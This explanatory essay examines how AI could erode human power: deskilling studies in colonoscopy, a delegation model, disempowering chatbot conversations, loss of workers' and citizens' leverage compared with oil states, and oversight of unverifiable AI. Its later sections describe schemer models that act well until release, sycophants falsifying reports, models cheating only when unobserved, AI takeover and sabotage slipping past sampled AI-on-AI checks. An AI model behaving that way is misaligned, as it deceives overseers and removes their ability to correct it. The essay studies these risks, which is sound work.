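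The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before the tool arrived with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

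Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that the result suggests even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they depend more on AI. That may be right, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

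There are other reasons for caution. Even when using AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. This was lower than their rate before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. That fits a general decline from overwork at least as well as a loss of skill. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could partly be regression to the mean. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

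Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, particularly for doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the tool was off. If so, they had picked up a bad habit, which should be easier to break than a lost skill is to regain.

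In a published letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and focus more on other things, such as making sure the camera covers the whole bowel lining. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Replying to these and other critics, three of the original researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

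The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) finds stronger evidence that AI helps while it is available. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues warn that such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group, who work without AI, may have become less skilled by using it at other times. But if even half the improvement is real, most patients are better off with a doctor who has come to rely on AI, as long as the AI keeps working.

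The Norwegian trial in Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is a better test of how doctors perform when they go back to working without AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

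Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies could both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The harm from relying on AI may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian result doesn't prove that experienced doctors lost no skill, because its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. AI also hadn't improved those doctors' detection rates, so they may never have relied on it much.

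### The "enrichment paradox"

Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens after decades of delegation. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, published in March, try to work this out with a mathematical model. Human ability H, the share of work that people delegate D, and the ability of AI K all run from 0 to 1. Ability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

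The first term is learning. People learn from the work they still do themselves, and they learn very slowly if they have almost no ability to build on. The second term is forgetting, which gets faster as people delegate more. Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

so people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and when others around them delegate. The Greek letters set the speed of learning, of forgetting, of the response to better AI and of social pressure.

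In these equations, delegation and loss of ability reinforce each other. Suppose AI has an ability of 0.9 and people have 0.8. If people's ability slips to 0.6, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, and the first term in the delegation equation triples for the same D. People then practise less and lose more ability. Relearning is slow even with no delegation. The product (H + 0.01)(1 − H) is about 0.26 when ability is 0.5 but only 0.01 when it is zero, so people who have lost all their ability start relearning about 25 times more slowly than people who have kept half.

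In simulations of 100 people, people's average ability stays above 0.8 as long as the AI's ability is below 0.8. It drops to 0.59 when the AI's ability reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when the AI's reaches 0.9. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 0.85. In the equations alone, the tipping point is 1, but random variation among the simulated people pushes some of them into full dependence earlier. The researchers named the "enrichment paradox" after a result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

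The paper also claims that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most human ability, but its own figures don't support this. With AI at 0.9, ability settles at 0.159 if nobody intervenes and at 0.305 with 20% practice, or about one day a week. That is a 92% increase, as the paper correctly reports elsewhere, but it is less than a third of full ability. Of the simulated policies, only 40% practice preserves more than half (0.528).

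None of these figures measures how much ability anyone has kept or lost. The researchers took forgetting rates from studies of students, colonoscopists, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots, using one measurement of decline for each group. One adjustable rate can always match one measurement, so the fit is not evidence for the model. In the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, more than the strictest policy in the simulations requires, and their detection rate still fell by a fifth within three months. The model attributes this fall to forgetting, but lack of practice is an unlikely explanation when the doctors were still practising that much.

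Park and colleagues also fitted the learning equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation follows the scores closely with only three parameters, but it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and almost all the data come from before students had capable AI. Schools also changed in many other ways over that period. The scores can't show whether ability collapses at a threshold, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from their model.

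The threshold may soon be testable. Park and colleagues compared AI with human experts on four professional tests and estimate that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, while they place calculators well inside the safe region. They acknowledge that test scores probably overstate what AI can do at work. But later AI models scored far above the threshold, so if their model is right, professionals who delegate heavily should eventually lose their skills abruptly.

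The assumption that people can hardly recover lost skills is the most doubtful part of the argument. Margondai and colleagues accept a century of memory research showing that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them. The equation for ability can't capture this because it doesn't distinguish a former expert from someone with the same current ability who was never an expert. The remaining worry is that relearning may take too long. A pilot may be able to regain her manual skills in a month of training, but not while the autopilot is failing. Likewise, a state that gave up military AI might be able to retrain its officers within a few years and still lose a war in the meantime.

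Also, only people who once learned a skill can relearn it. All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had done at least 100 colonoscopies before researchers began counting. As with the lenders' credit officers, the skill would die out if hospitals stopped teaching it, even if no doctor ever forgot it.

### Handing over judgement in conversation

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go using satellite navigation. They are more concerned about people who let AI shape what they believe and want. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

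They illustrate this with a resident deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It could pressure her to rank economic growth above nature, contrary to her own values. Or it could misstate her view in a public comment she asked it to write.

A January 2026 paper examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe", mostly for the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment, because transcripts rarely reveal what people truly value. The paper gives the example of a doctor, who has a lot of this potential because she controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. She disempowers the patient only if she acts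 against what the patient considers their own interest, and medicine trains doctors in ethics partly to prevent this.

Severe potential was rare. The most common type, in which the AI might distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The other two types were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The team also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs and acted on them (0.048%) or had taken actions that went against their values (0.018%).

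The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them, and seemed to send the messages as written. A few came back full of regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

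Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a company that trained its AI to please people could easily make the problem worse. Such conversations became more common in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, but it may be that different people started sending feedback.

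The estimates are rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an AI rating within that margin could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". The team could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so it probably missed many cases. But some people who ask for a ready-made message may get exactly what they want. The team also didn't compare AI with other sources of advice, such as friends, horoscopes and human experts, which mislead people too.

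This shows that some people let AI decide personal matters in which nobody is competing with them, not that they can't do without it. Sharma and colleagues worry about what happens when there is competition, and expect people to lose first to teams of humans and AI rather than to AI on its own. If the most successful teams are those whose human members defer to the AI even on questions of value, the results will reflect human values less and less, even though every team still has a person in it.

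## What leverage do people lose when their work is no longer needed?

People who keep their skills and make up their own minds can still lose power if nobody needs their work. A company listens to an engineer partly because she could resign, and it may stop listening once an AI can replace her. She has then lost leverage, the influence that comes from being able to withhold something others need, such as labour, taxes or obedience. Leverage often works even when nobody uses it, like the implicit control Kulveit and colleagues describe.

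### Strikes and taxes

Suppose a port earns $10 million a day and its dockers can shut it completely. A ten-day strike would cost the owners $100 million, so they would be better off accepting any demand that cost less than that. If automated cranes could handle 95% of the cargo without the dockers, the same strike would cost only $5 million. The dockers would still have the legal right to strike, but they could win far less by striking.

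Some workers may gain leverage before everyone loses it. If twenty technicians could still stop every crane, they would have as much leverage as the whole workforce once had. But the owners could afford to make those technicians rich, which wouldn't help the dockers.

Strikes also put pressure on governments. Rudolf Laine's essay on what happens when AI can replace human labour, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, points out that a state has to care if an important sector stops work, because its own power depends on that sector. People can also argue that investing in them will make the country stronger in ten years. Neither the strike nor the argument would work on a state whose economy and army ran on AI.

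Taxes give people leverage even if they never refuse to pay. Suppose harsh rule drives people abroad or out of work and cuts the taxes they pay by a third. A government that gets 90% of its revenue from them loses 30% of its revenue, while one that gets only 10% from them and the rest from AI companies loses about 3%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or support human innovation, and would lose little by taking back civil liberties. It could still tax what people buy, but if it had given them the money, it would only be getting some of it back.

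### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A government that wants to use force against its own people needs others to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that it can't treat the groups from which it recruits its soldiers and police too badly, because the security forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Individuals can also refuse an order. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) adds that employees can expose their employer's crimes. Its claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, is too hopeful as a general rule. Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989, and many other armies have done the same.

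But refusal can matter even if it is rare. Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officers, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If robots replace most of the army and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Real officers watch each other, and each is more likely to obey if the rest do, so large plots have better odds than they would if officers decided independently, but they are still harder to carry out than small ones.

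Automation could also make some coups harder. Laine expects that fewer people will have a say in what an AI army does, but that its commanders will control it more tightly because software can enforce who may give which orders. A general might then find it harder to turn the army against the president, though it would be easier for the president to use it against everyone else.

### What votes, property, law and protest depend on

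People without this leverage would still have votes, property, legal rights and the ability to protest. But a vote removes a government only if officials and soldiers act on the result. Likewise, a court can order a ministry to return someone's house, but somebody has to make the ministry comply.

Protests work partly by persuading people and partly by disrupting things. Protesters could still persuade people if the state didn't use AI to stop them in advance, but blocking the road to an office matters less if nobody needs to get there.

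Rights can still have value when AI carries them out. AI officials that reliably followed election results and court orders would protect voters better than human officials who take bribes. But they could follow someone else's orders just as reliably, and citizens would then have nothing to withhold in response.

### Did states treat people well because they needed them?

Duvenaud argues that this leverage explains most of what is good about Western government. He said on 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years "because they've needed us", and in particular because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he added. Wiblin made the same point historically, saying that liberal democracy appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution, spread because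 it made countries richer and stronger, and got a further push from office work, which required education.

Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. But being needed isn't enough to secure rights. Medieval lords needed their peasants and gave them few rights, because a peasant could grow grain without being free. Duvenaud's explanation therefore requires that freedom made people more useful, as it plausibly did for scientists and entrepreneurs. The explanation works less well for the right to vote, since China needs educated workers as much as any country does, and they cannot vote out its government.

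Duvenaud goes further and argues that free citizens would become a burden to the state. If people's only income were a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), the main way to get richer would be to campaign for a larger share. In interview highlights posted by Wiblin, Duvenaud compares such people to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He thinks a state could not survive if 30% or 40% of its people had time to agitate and were as free to do so as they are today, so governments would restrict protest. Governments would also have less reason to let people move freely, since nobody would have to commute.

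This is the weakest part of Duvenaud's case. Pensioners already have plenty of free time and often live on money from the state, yet their political activity is mostly voting and writing letters. He also concedes that people could campaign together for a larger payment to everyone, which would not set them against each other.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this loss of leverage to the effects of oil wealth. States that live on income from a natural resource, known as rentier states, can neglect their people because they do not depend on them for revenue. Such countries tend to end up poorer and worse governed than countries with more varied economies, a pattern called the "resource curse". The intelligence curse is the AI equivalent, in which powerful organisations lose their incentive to invest in people once they can get what they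 want from AI.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people now. People produce taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Drago and Laine think AI would weaken both reasons, and they expect the effect to be worse than that of oil wealth. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare their people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

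They also answer the objection that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but someone has to pay for the school, and a state has less reason to pay if it gains nothing from educated citizens.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a similar share elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway relies heavily on oil and is still one of the best-governed countries in the world, so a high share alone does not show that a government has stopped caring about its people.

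Laine's earlier essay gives three reasons why states began to care more about people: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentives that Duvenaud emphasises. AI would remove the incentives, but it would make generosity much cheaper, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. How much people would lose therefore depends on how much of states' concern for them came from the incentives.

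### What oil did to democracy

The comparison with oil is useful because political scientists have tested whether oil makes states less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's democracy score five years earlier. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil exports was associated with a 0.49-point fall in the score. A state as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points.

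Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and buy their support, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And an economy built on oil may not draw people into the education and specialised jobs that tend to produce demands for democracy. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the argument about leverage, because farming needs many more workers than drilling.

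The effect was much smaller in rich countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. The difference arises mainly because the same oil makes up a smaller share of a richer economy. The leading AI countries are rich or fairly rich, but AI could become most of a rich economy, and in that case the model gives no reason to expect a smaller effect.

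Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. They judged that resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of the 53 states that relied on them most. Ross had reported in a footnote to his own paper that when he ran his model in a similar way, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

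Andersen and Ross (2014) replied using Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agreed that there was no curse before the 1970s, but found a strong one from about 1980, even when they compared countries with their own past. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil democratized at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the ratio was five to one. They also pointed out that the verdict on the 53 states lacked a comparison group. Most of those states had become more democratic, but states without oil had democratized faster.

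Andersen and Ross have a good explanation for the timing. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and rulers got the money.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth hinders democracy. In a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. But *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. Oil has probably helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

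### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Norway and Botswana are the usual counterexamples, and *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names both as successes. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. It has saved the proceeds in a fund that *The Intelligence Curse* puts at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway never depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait did. In Ross's data, Norway's fuel exports were 13% of GDP, compared with Kuwait's 46%.

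Botswana is a harder case for the theory because its state has relied largely on diamonds and still answered to its voters. It was the most mineral-dependent country in Ross's data, with mineral exports worth 35% of GDP. By his estimate, that should have lowered its democracy score by about 1.6 points. Yet it has held multiparty elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since then.

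Dictators with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt.

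If that is right, people in oil states who paid little tax still had leverage, because they could threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat and use autonomous drones against an uprising. AI may therefore reduce people's leverage more than oil did. Oil made rulers less dependent on taxpayers, but they still needed human soldiers and worried about crowds.

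In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. Most of the countries in the oil studies had weak institutions when the money arrived, whereas many of the countries that could rely on AI profits are old democracies. AI profits also go to companies first, as oil profits did before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found no curse in that period. This is only partly reassuring, because the oil companies were foreign, while a large AI company can lobby its own government. A government that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income would also move closer to the position of the oil states after 1980.

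### Mass armies and the vote

Military service is another test case, because states have already stopped needing most of their soldiers. From the late eighteenth century, they replaced mercenaries with large conscript armies. An economics paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni argues that rulers then had to make people willing to fight, so they provided more public services, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017).

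It is less clear whether conscripts also won the vote. *The martial origins of democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2017) compared conscription and voting rights across countries since the Napoleonic wars, and found that conscription made a state more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. This fits the argument about leverage, since a government needs its conscripts most when it is fighting. It also suggests that the leverage was brief, and that people had to turn it into a lasting right while they had it.

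*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither took the vote away from anyone. This suggests that states' need for soldiers was not the only reason people had the vote.

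Democracy spread quickly at the end of the twentieth century. According to Our World in Data's *The rise of electoral democracy*, 165 countries had elected parliaments and governments in 2025, down from a peak of 176 in 2016, but military coups and civil wars caused several of the recent losses.

Rights can outlast the leverage that helped to win them. But states that no longer needed mass armies still needed workers and taxpayers, so people had lost only one kind of leverage. No state has yet been able to do without its people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

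Weapons can either concentrate power or spread it. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, after which power spread out and inequality fell. Military AI would resemble bronze if it needed data centres that only a few governments could afford. It would be more like iron if anyone could build an effective drone in a garage, though people might not want so many of their neighbours to be armed.

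### Pensioners, children and shareholders

Many people already have rights without being needed. Children can't strike or vote, and most pensioners have stopped working, but rich countries spend a great deal on both, so usefulness can't be the state's only reason for supporting people.

If nobody's work were needed, nobody would have the leverage to protect anyone else. People who don't work today are usually said to be protected by those whose work is still needed. Children have working parents and will become workers themselves. Pensioners have working children, and today's workers expect to grow old.

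Pensioners cannot show us what would happen if everyone lost their leverage, as this reply says, but it doesn't explain why people who have leverage use it for others. Workers would save money by abandoning severely disabled people who will never work and have no family, yet most rich countries look after them, however imperfectly. Some of this protection comes from compassion and habit, which could survive automation. The people who commanded the AI might be generous too.

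People would lose their means of responding if the state stopped being generous. If a government cuts pensions today, workers can join the pensioners in voting it out, and the government needs those workers too much to ignore the result. People who depended on the goodwill of an automated state would need that goodwill to last through every change of leader. Laine therefore wants people to lock it in while they still have leverage. He thinks democracy is the best thing in people's favour, but adds that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. States that spend a lot on their people might also fall behind states that don't.

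Another objection, which Wiblin put to Duvenaud, is that people will own the AI systems and receive the profits, so they should end up richer and more powerful than before. In the highlights Wiblin posted, Duvenaud replies that owning things has not always been enough. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once owned everything and became figureheads.

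Aristocrats are a poor comparison for people who own shares in AI companies, because aristocrats owned land while other people owned the factories. These shareholders would own the new source of wealth. Kings are a better comparison, since they kept their titles but lost control. They lost it to parliaments and ministers who controlled taxes and armies, so power moved from one group of people to another. Shareholders could similarly lose control to the executives who run the AI, or to the AI itself. In any case, most people own few shares or none, so share ownership would give them little leverage.

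### Power for a few, or for nobody

When most people lose their leverage, a few others may gain it. In his book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin, Garrison Lovely treats obsolescence as a political problem and blames "a tiny group of people" backed by very rich organisations. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans". He imagines AI companies so important that cutting off a country's access to their systems would be like calling a national strike against it. The power to withhold something essential would then have passed from millions of workers to a few boards of directors.

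Laine argues that money in particular would become more powerful. At present, rich people struggle to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX, and it had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX achieved far more because it had better people. Once anyone who can pay for the computing power is able to run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer, talented people will no longer be able to outcompete rich ones. Laine fears this would create a permanent ruling class, even if everyone else lives comfortably.

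Kulveit and colleagues consider a different possibility, in which no human group holds power because it has passed to AI systems that even their nominal owners cannot direct. Duvenaud expects competition to force any party that wins power to disempower the population, whatever that party promised.

We can tell the two outcomes apart by asking whether anyone could change course. If a president or five chief executives could order the AI systems to share their output with everyone, and the systems would obey, a few people hold the power. If nobody could give such an order and have it obeyed, humans in general have lost power.

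The same measure can reduce one of these dangers and increase the other. AI that obeys its owner perfectly makes it less likely that humanity loses control, but it also gives the owner an army that never refuses an order. AI that refuses some orders, as a conscientious officer would, protects citizens from their rulers, but people then have to trust it to refuse the right ones.

One outcome could also lead to the other. A ruler with a fully automated state would need almost nobody's consent, but he would depend on AI more completely than any earlier ruler depended on his army. Like the military leaders in Christiano's scenario, he would have no other force to use if the AI stopped obeying him, and the public he had disarmed could not help him.

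## Can people stay in charge of systems they cannot check?

People could lose control of AI systems while keeping all their formal rights, and without a warning as clear as an automated army disobeying its ruler. Imagine a finance minister whose AI drafts the budget, collects the taxes and manages the national debt. She can send the budget back or turn the AI off, and parliament can vote the budget down. But she can't tell whether the budget is any good, and nobody in the country still knows how to run the tax system by hand.

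The switch helps her only if she knows when to use it. Suppose turning the AI off would cost the country $50 billion, and leaving it on would cost $200 billion if it turned out to be disloyal. If p is the chance that it is disloyal, turning it off is worthwhile when

200p > 50

which means when p is above 25%. The more the country relies on the AI, the more it costs to turn it off. If that cost rises to $180 billion, the minister has to be more than 90% sure that the AI is disloyal, and she is unlikely to be that sure of anything about a system whose work she can't judge. If it rises above $200 billion, she does better to leave the AI on even if she is certain.

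She would then have full formal authority over the AI but very little practical power. She might still get everything she wanted, but only if the AI happened to share her goals.

### The eight-year-old heir

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra compares humanity to an eight-year-old heir hiring an adult to run his $1 trillion company, invest his money and decide where he goes to school. He sees no CVs and can't ask for references, so he must rely on interviews and work trials that he makes up himself.

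Cotra sorts the applicants into three kinds. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever makes him happy now, or follow the letter of his instructions, regardless of what happens later. Schemers have their own plans and want the job for its money and power.

The child could ask each applicant to explain their strategy, but he would pick the one that sounded best to an eight-year-old. He could show them how he would make decisions and hire whoever copied him most closely, but a company run that way would soon fail. Or he could let several applicants take charge for a while and keep the one who seemed to make the most money. But a Sycophant who hid a bad quarter might then beat a Saint who admitted to one, and a Schemer would behave perfectly until the trial was over.

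The hiring process stands for training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model so that it scores better, often according to human judges. Cotra's example of a Sycophant is a financial adviser model that gets high scores when its customers seem to be making a lot of money. It might learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very well until they collapse.

Cotra's hypothetical example of a Schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always helps it design better drugs, so its aim might become learning physics instead of helping people. Later it knows enough to recognise that it is in training and that its developers would change this aim if they noticed it, so it acts exactly as a Saint would until its release.

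### Where the comparison fails

Developers have some advantages over the child. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the main difference is that developers start with a random model and change it a little at a time, while the child has to choose from a pool of finished candidates. Developers might therefore be able to make the model honest while it is still too weak to deceive them.

Researchers disagree about how carefully people would have to judge a model's answers during training. Some compare it to bringing up a child, who gets away with stealing a few sweets but still learns that going behind people's backs doesn't usually work. Others think even rare mistakes would be enough to produce a deceptive model. If people judge a million answers and wrongly reward a deceptive one every 10,000 times, a model that deceives them only on those occasions collects 100 more rewards than an honest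 model, so training favours it. Cotra said there was little experimental work to settle the question.

Developers can also test a model in ways that nobody can test a job applicant. They can run copies of it in thousands of invented situations, including some that give it a chance to steal, and change one detail at a time to see what changes its behavior. They can also try to work out what is happening inside it. But copying also makes a bad choice more dangerous, because a developer who releases the wrong model may put millions of copies of it to work, rather than the one bad employee a child gets by hiring the wrong adult.

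Suppose a test catches a model cheating, and the developers train it to stop. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only when nobody will notice. Either way, the cheating disappears from the tests. Cotra called this one of the things she worries about most, because developers would feel safer in both cases.

The story also leaves out the company that supplies the candidates. Most people and governments don't train their own AI, so they are more like a child who hires an adult through an agency. The adult could be working for the agency, just as an AI could be serving the company that trained it.

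### Whose side is the AI on?

If the finance minister's AI is aligned with her, relying on it could make her more powerful than any of her predecessors. People who hire a good lawyer can't judge most of the lawyer's work either, but they are more likely to win than if they argued the case themselves. The lawyer warns them if the case is weak and lets them decide whether to settle. An aligned AI would likewise tell the minister that her tax cut would cause a deficit, but would carry out the cut if she still wanted it. If she worried about relying on the AI too much, it would help her train officials to work without it.

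The minister's power over other countries might not grow, because they would have good AI too. If two neighbours in a dispute both hire excellent lawyers, each wins about as often as before, but neither can now do without one. But the minister could get more done where nobody was working against her, such as collecting taxes from people who had forgotten to pay.

If the AI is loyal to the company that made it, much of the minister's power passes to that company. The company can get what it wants through advice she has no reason to question, without threatening to cut off her access to the AI.

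Suppose the ministry awards 1,000 contracts a year, and the company's business partners would win about 100 of them on merit. If the AI slightly favours them, they might win 120. No single award would look wrong, and even the total could just about be luck, since it would normally vary by about ten either way. But after five years the partners would have 600 contracts instead of 500, which is far too many to be luck. The minister could discover the bias without being able to judge any one decision, as long as somebody knew roughly how many contracts the partners deserved. This method needs many similar decisions, so it wouldn't work for a peace treaty, since she might only ever sign one.

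In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in 2026, Cotra discussed a more drastic possibility, that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best AI for itself until it was powerful enough to challenge the US government. She thought close competition would make this harder, because investors would press the company to sell its best models. She expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI first starts to automate AI research, though the gaps might widen afterwards. Competition gives customers access to good AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will act in their interests.

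The company could also be wrong about whom its AI serves. If the AI is misaligned, neither the minister nor the company is in charge. A Sycophant wouldn't rebel, but it would send the minister falsely high revenue figures until the government couldn't pay its nurses. A Schemer might try to take over.

If the world's armies already depended on AI, AI systems could take over by refusing to obey. They wouldn't need to be vastly more intelligent than humans, as people often imagine, because they wouldn't have to defeat those armies. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that control can fail even if AI doesn't surpass people in every field, because more limited systems are hard enough to control when they are widespread or when important decisions depend on them.

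The obsolescence regime doesn't guarantee that AI systems would win a conflict with people, because AI systems without human help might be even weaker than people without AI. As long as people still run the chip factories and repair the power plants, rebelling AI systems would eventually run out of working machines unless they could bribe or threaten people into maintaining the machines. They would also need enough other AI systems to join them. If most of an army's AI systems stayed loyal, its commanders could use those against the rest.

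### Using AI to check AI

That possibility underlies a common proposal to have AI systems check each other. One AI might write code while a second looks for hidden flaws and a third watches both. In the 2026 interview, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely increasingly on AI in their safety work as the AI improved. Wiblin remarked in introducing the interview that this sounds circular, but Cotra doesn't think it is absurd. Similarly, cars helped criminals get away, but the police then got cars too.

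Her main concern is that only about 12 months might pass between AI automating AI research and AI becoming too powerful to control. She would much rather that took ten or twenty years. During that period, people would also face her dilemma with the AI's own safety work, and would have to choose between checking it slowly and handing AI the power to take over.

Suppose AI does a laboratory's research 100 times as fast as the staff could, and the staff can check a piece of work in a tenth of the time it would take them to do it. If they check everything, the laboratory works only ten times as fast as it did without AI, because checking takes up all their time. A rival that checks nothing works 100 times as fast. The laboratory could keep up by checking one piece in ten. That would soon reveal a fault that was present in 1% of the work. But if the AI sabotaged a single crucial piece, the staff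 would have only a 10% chance of checking it.

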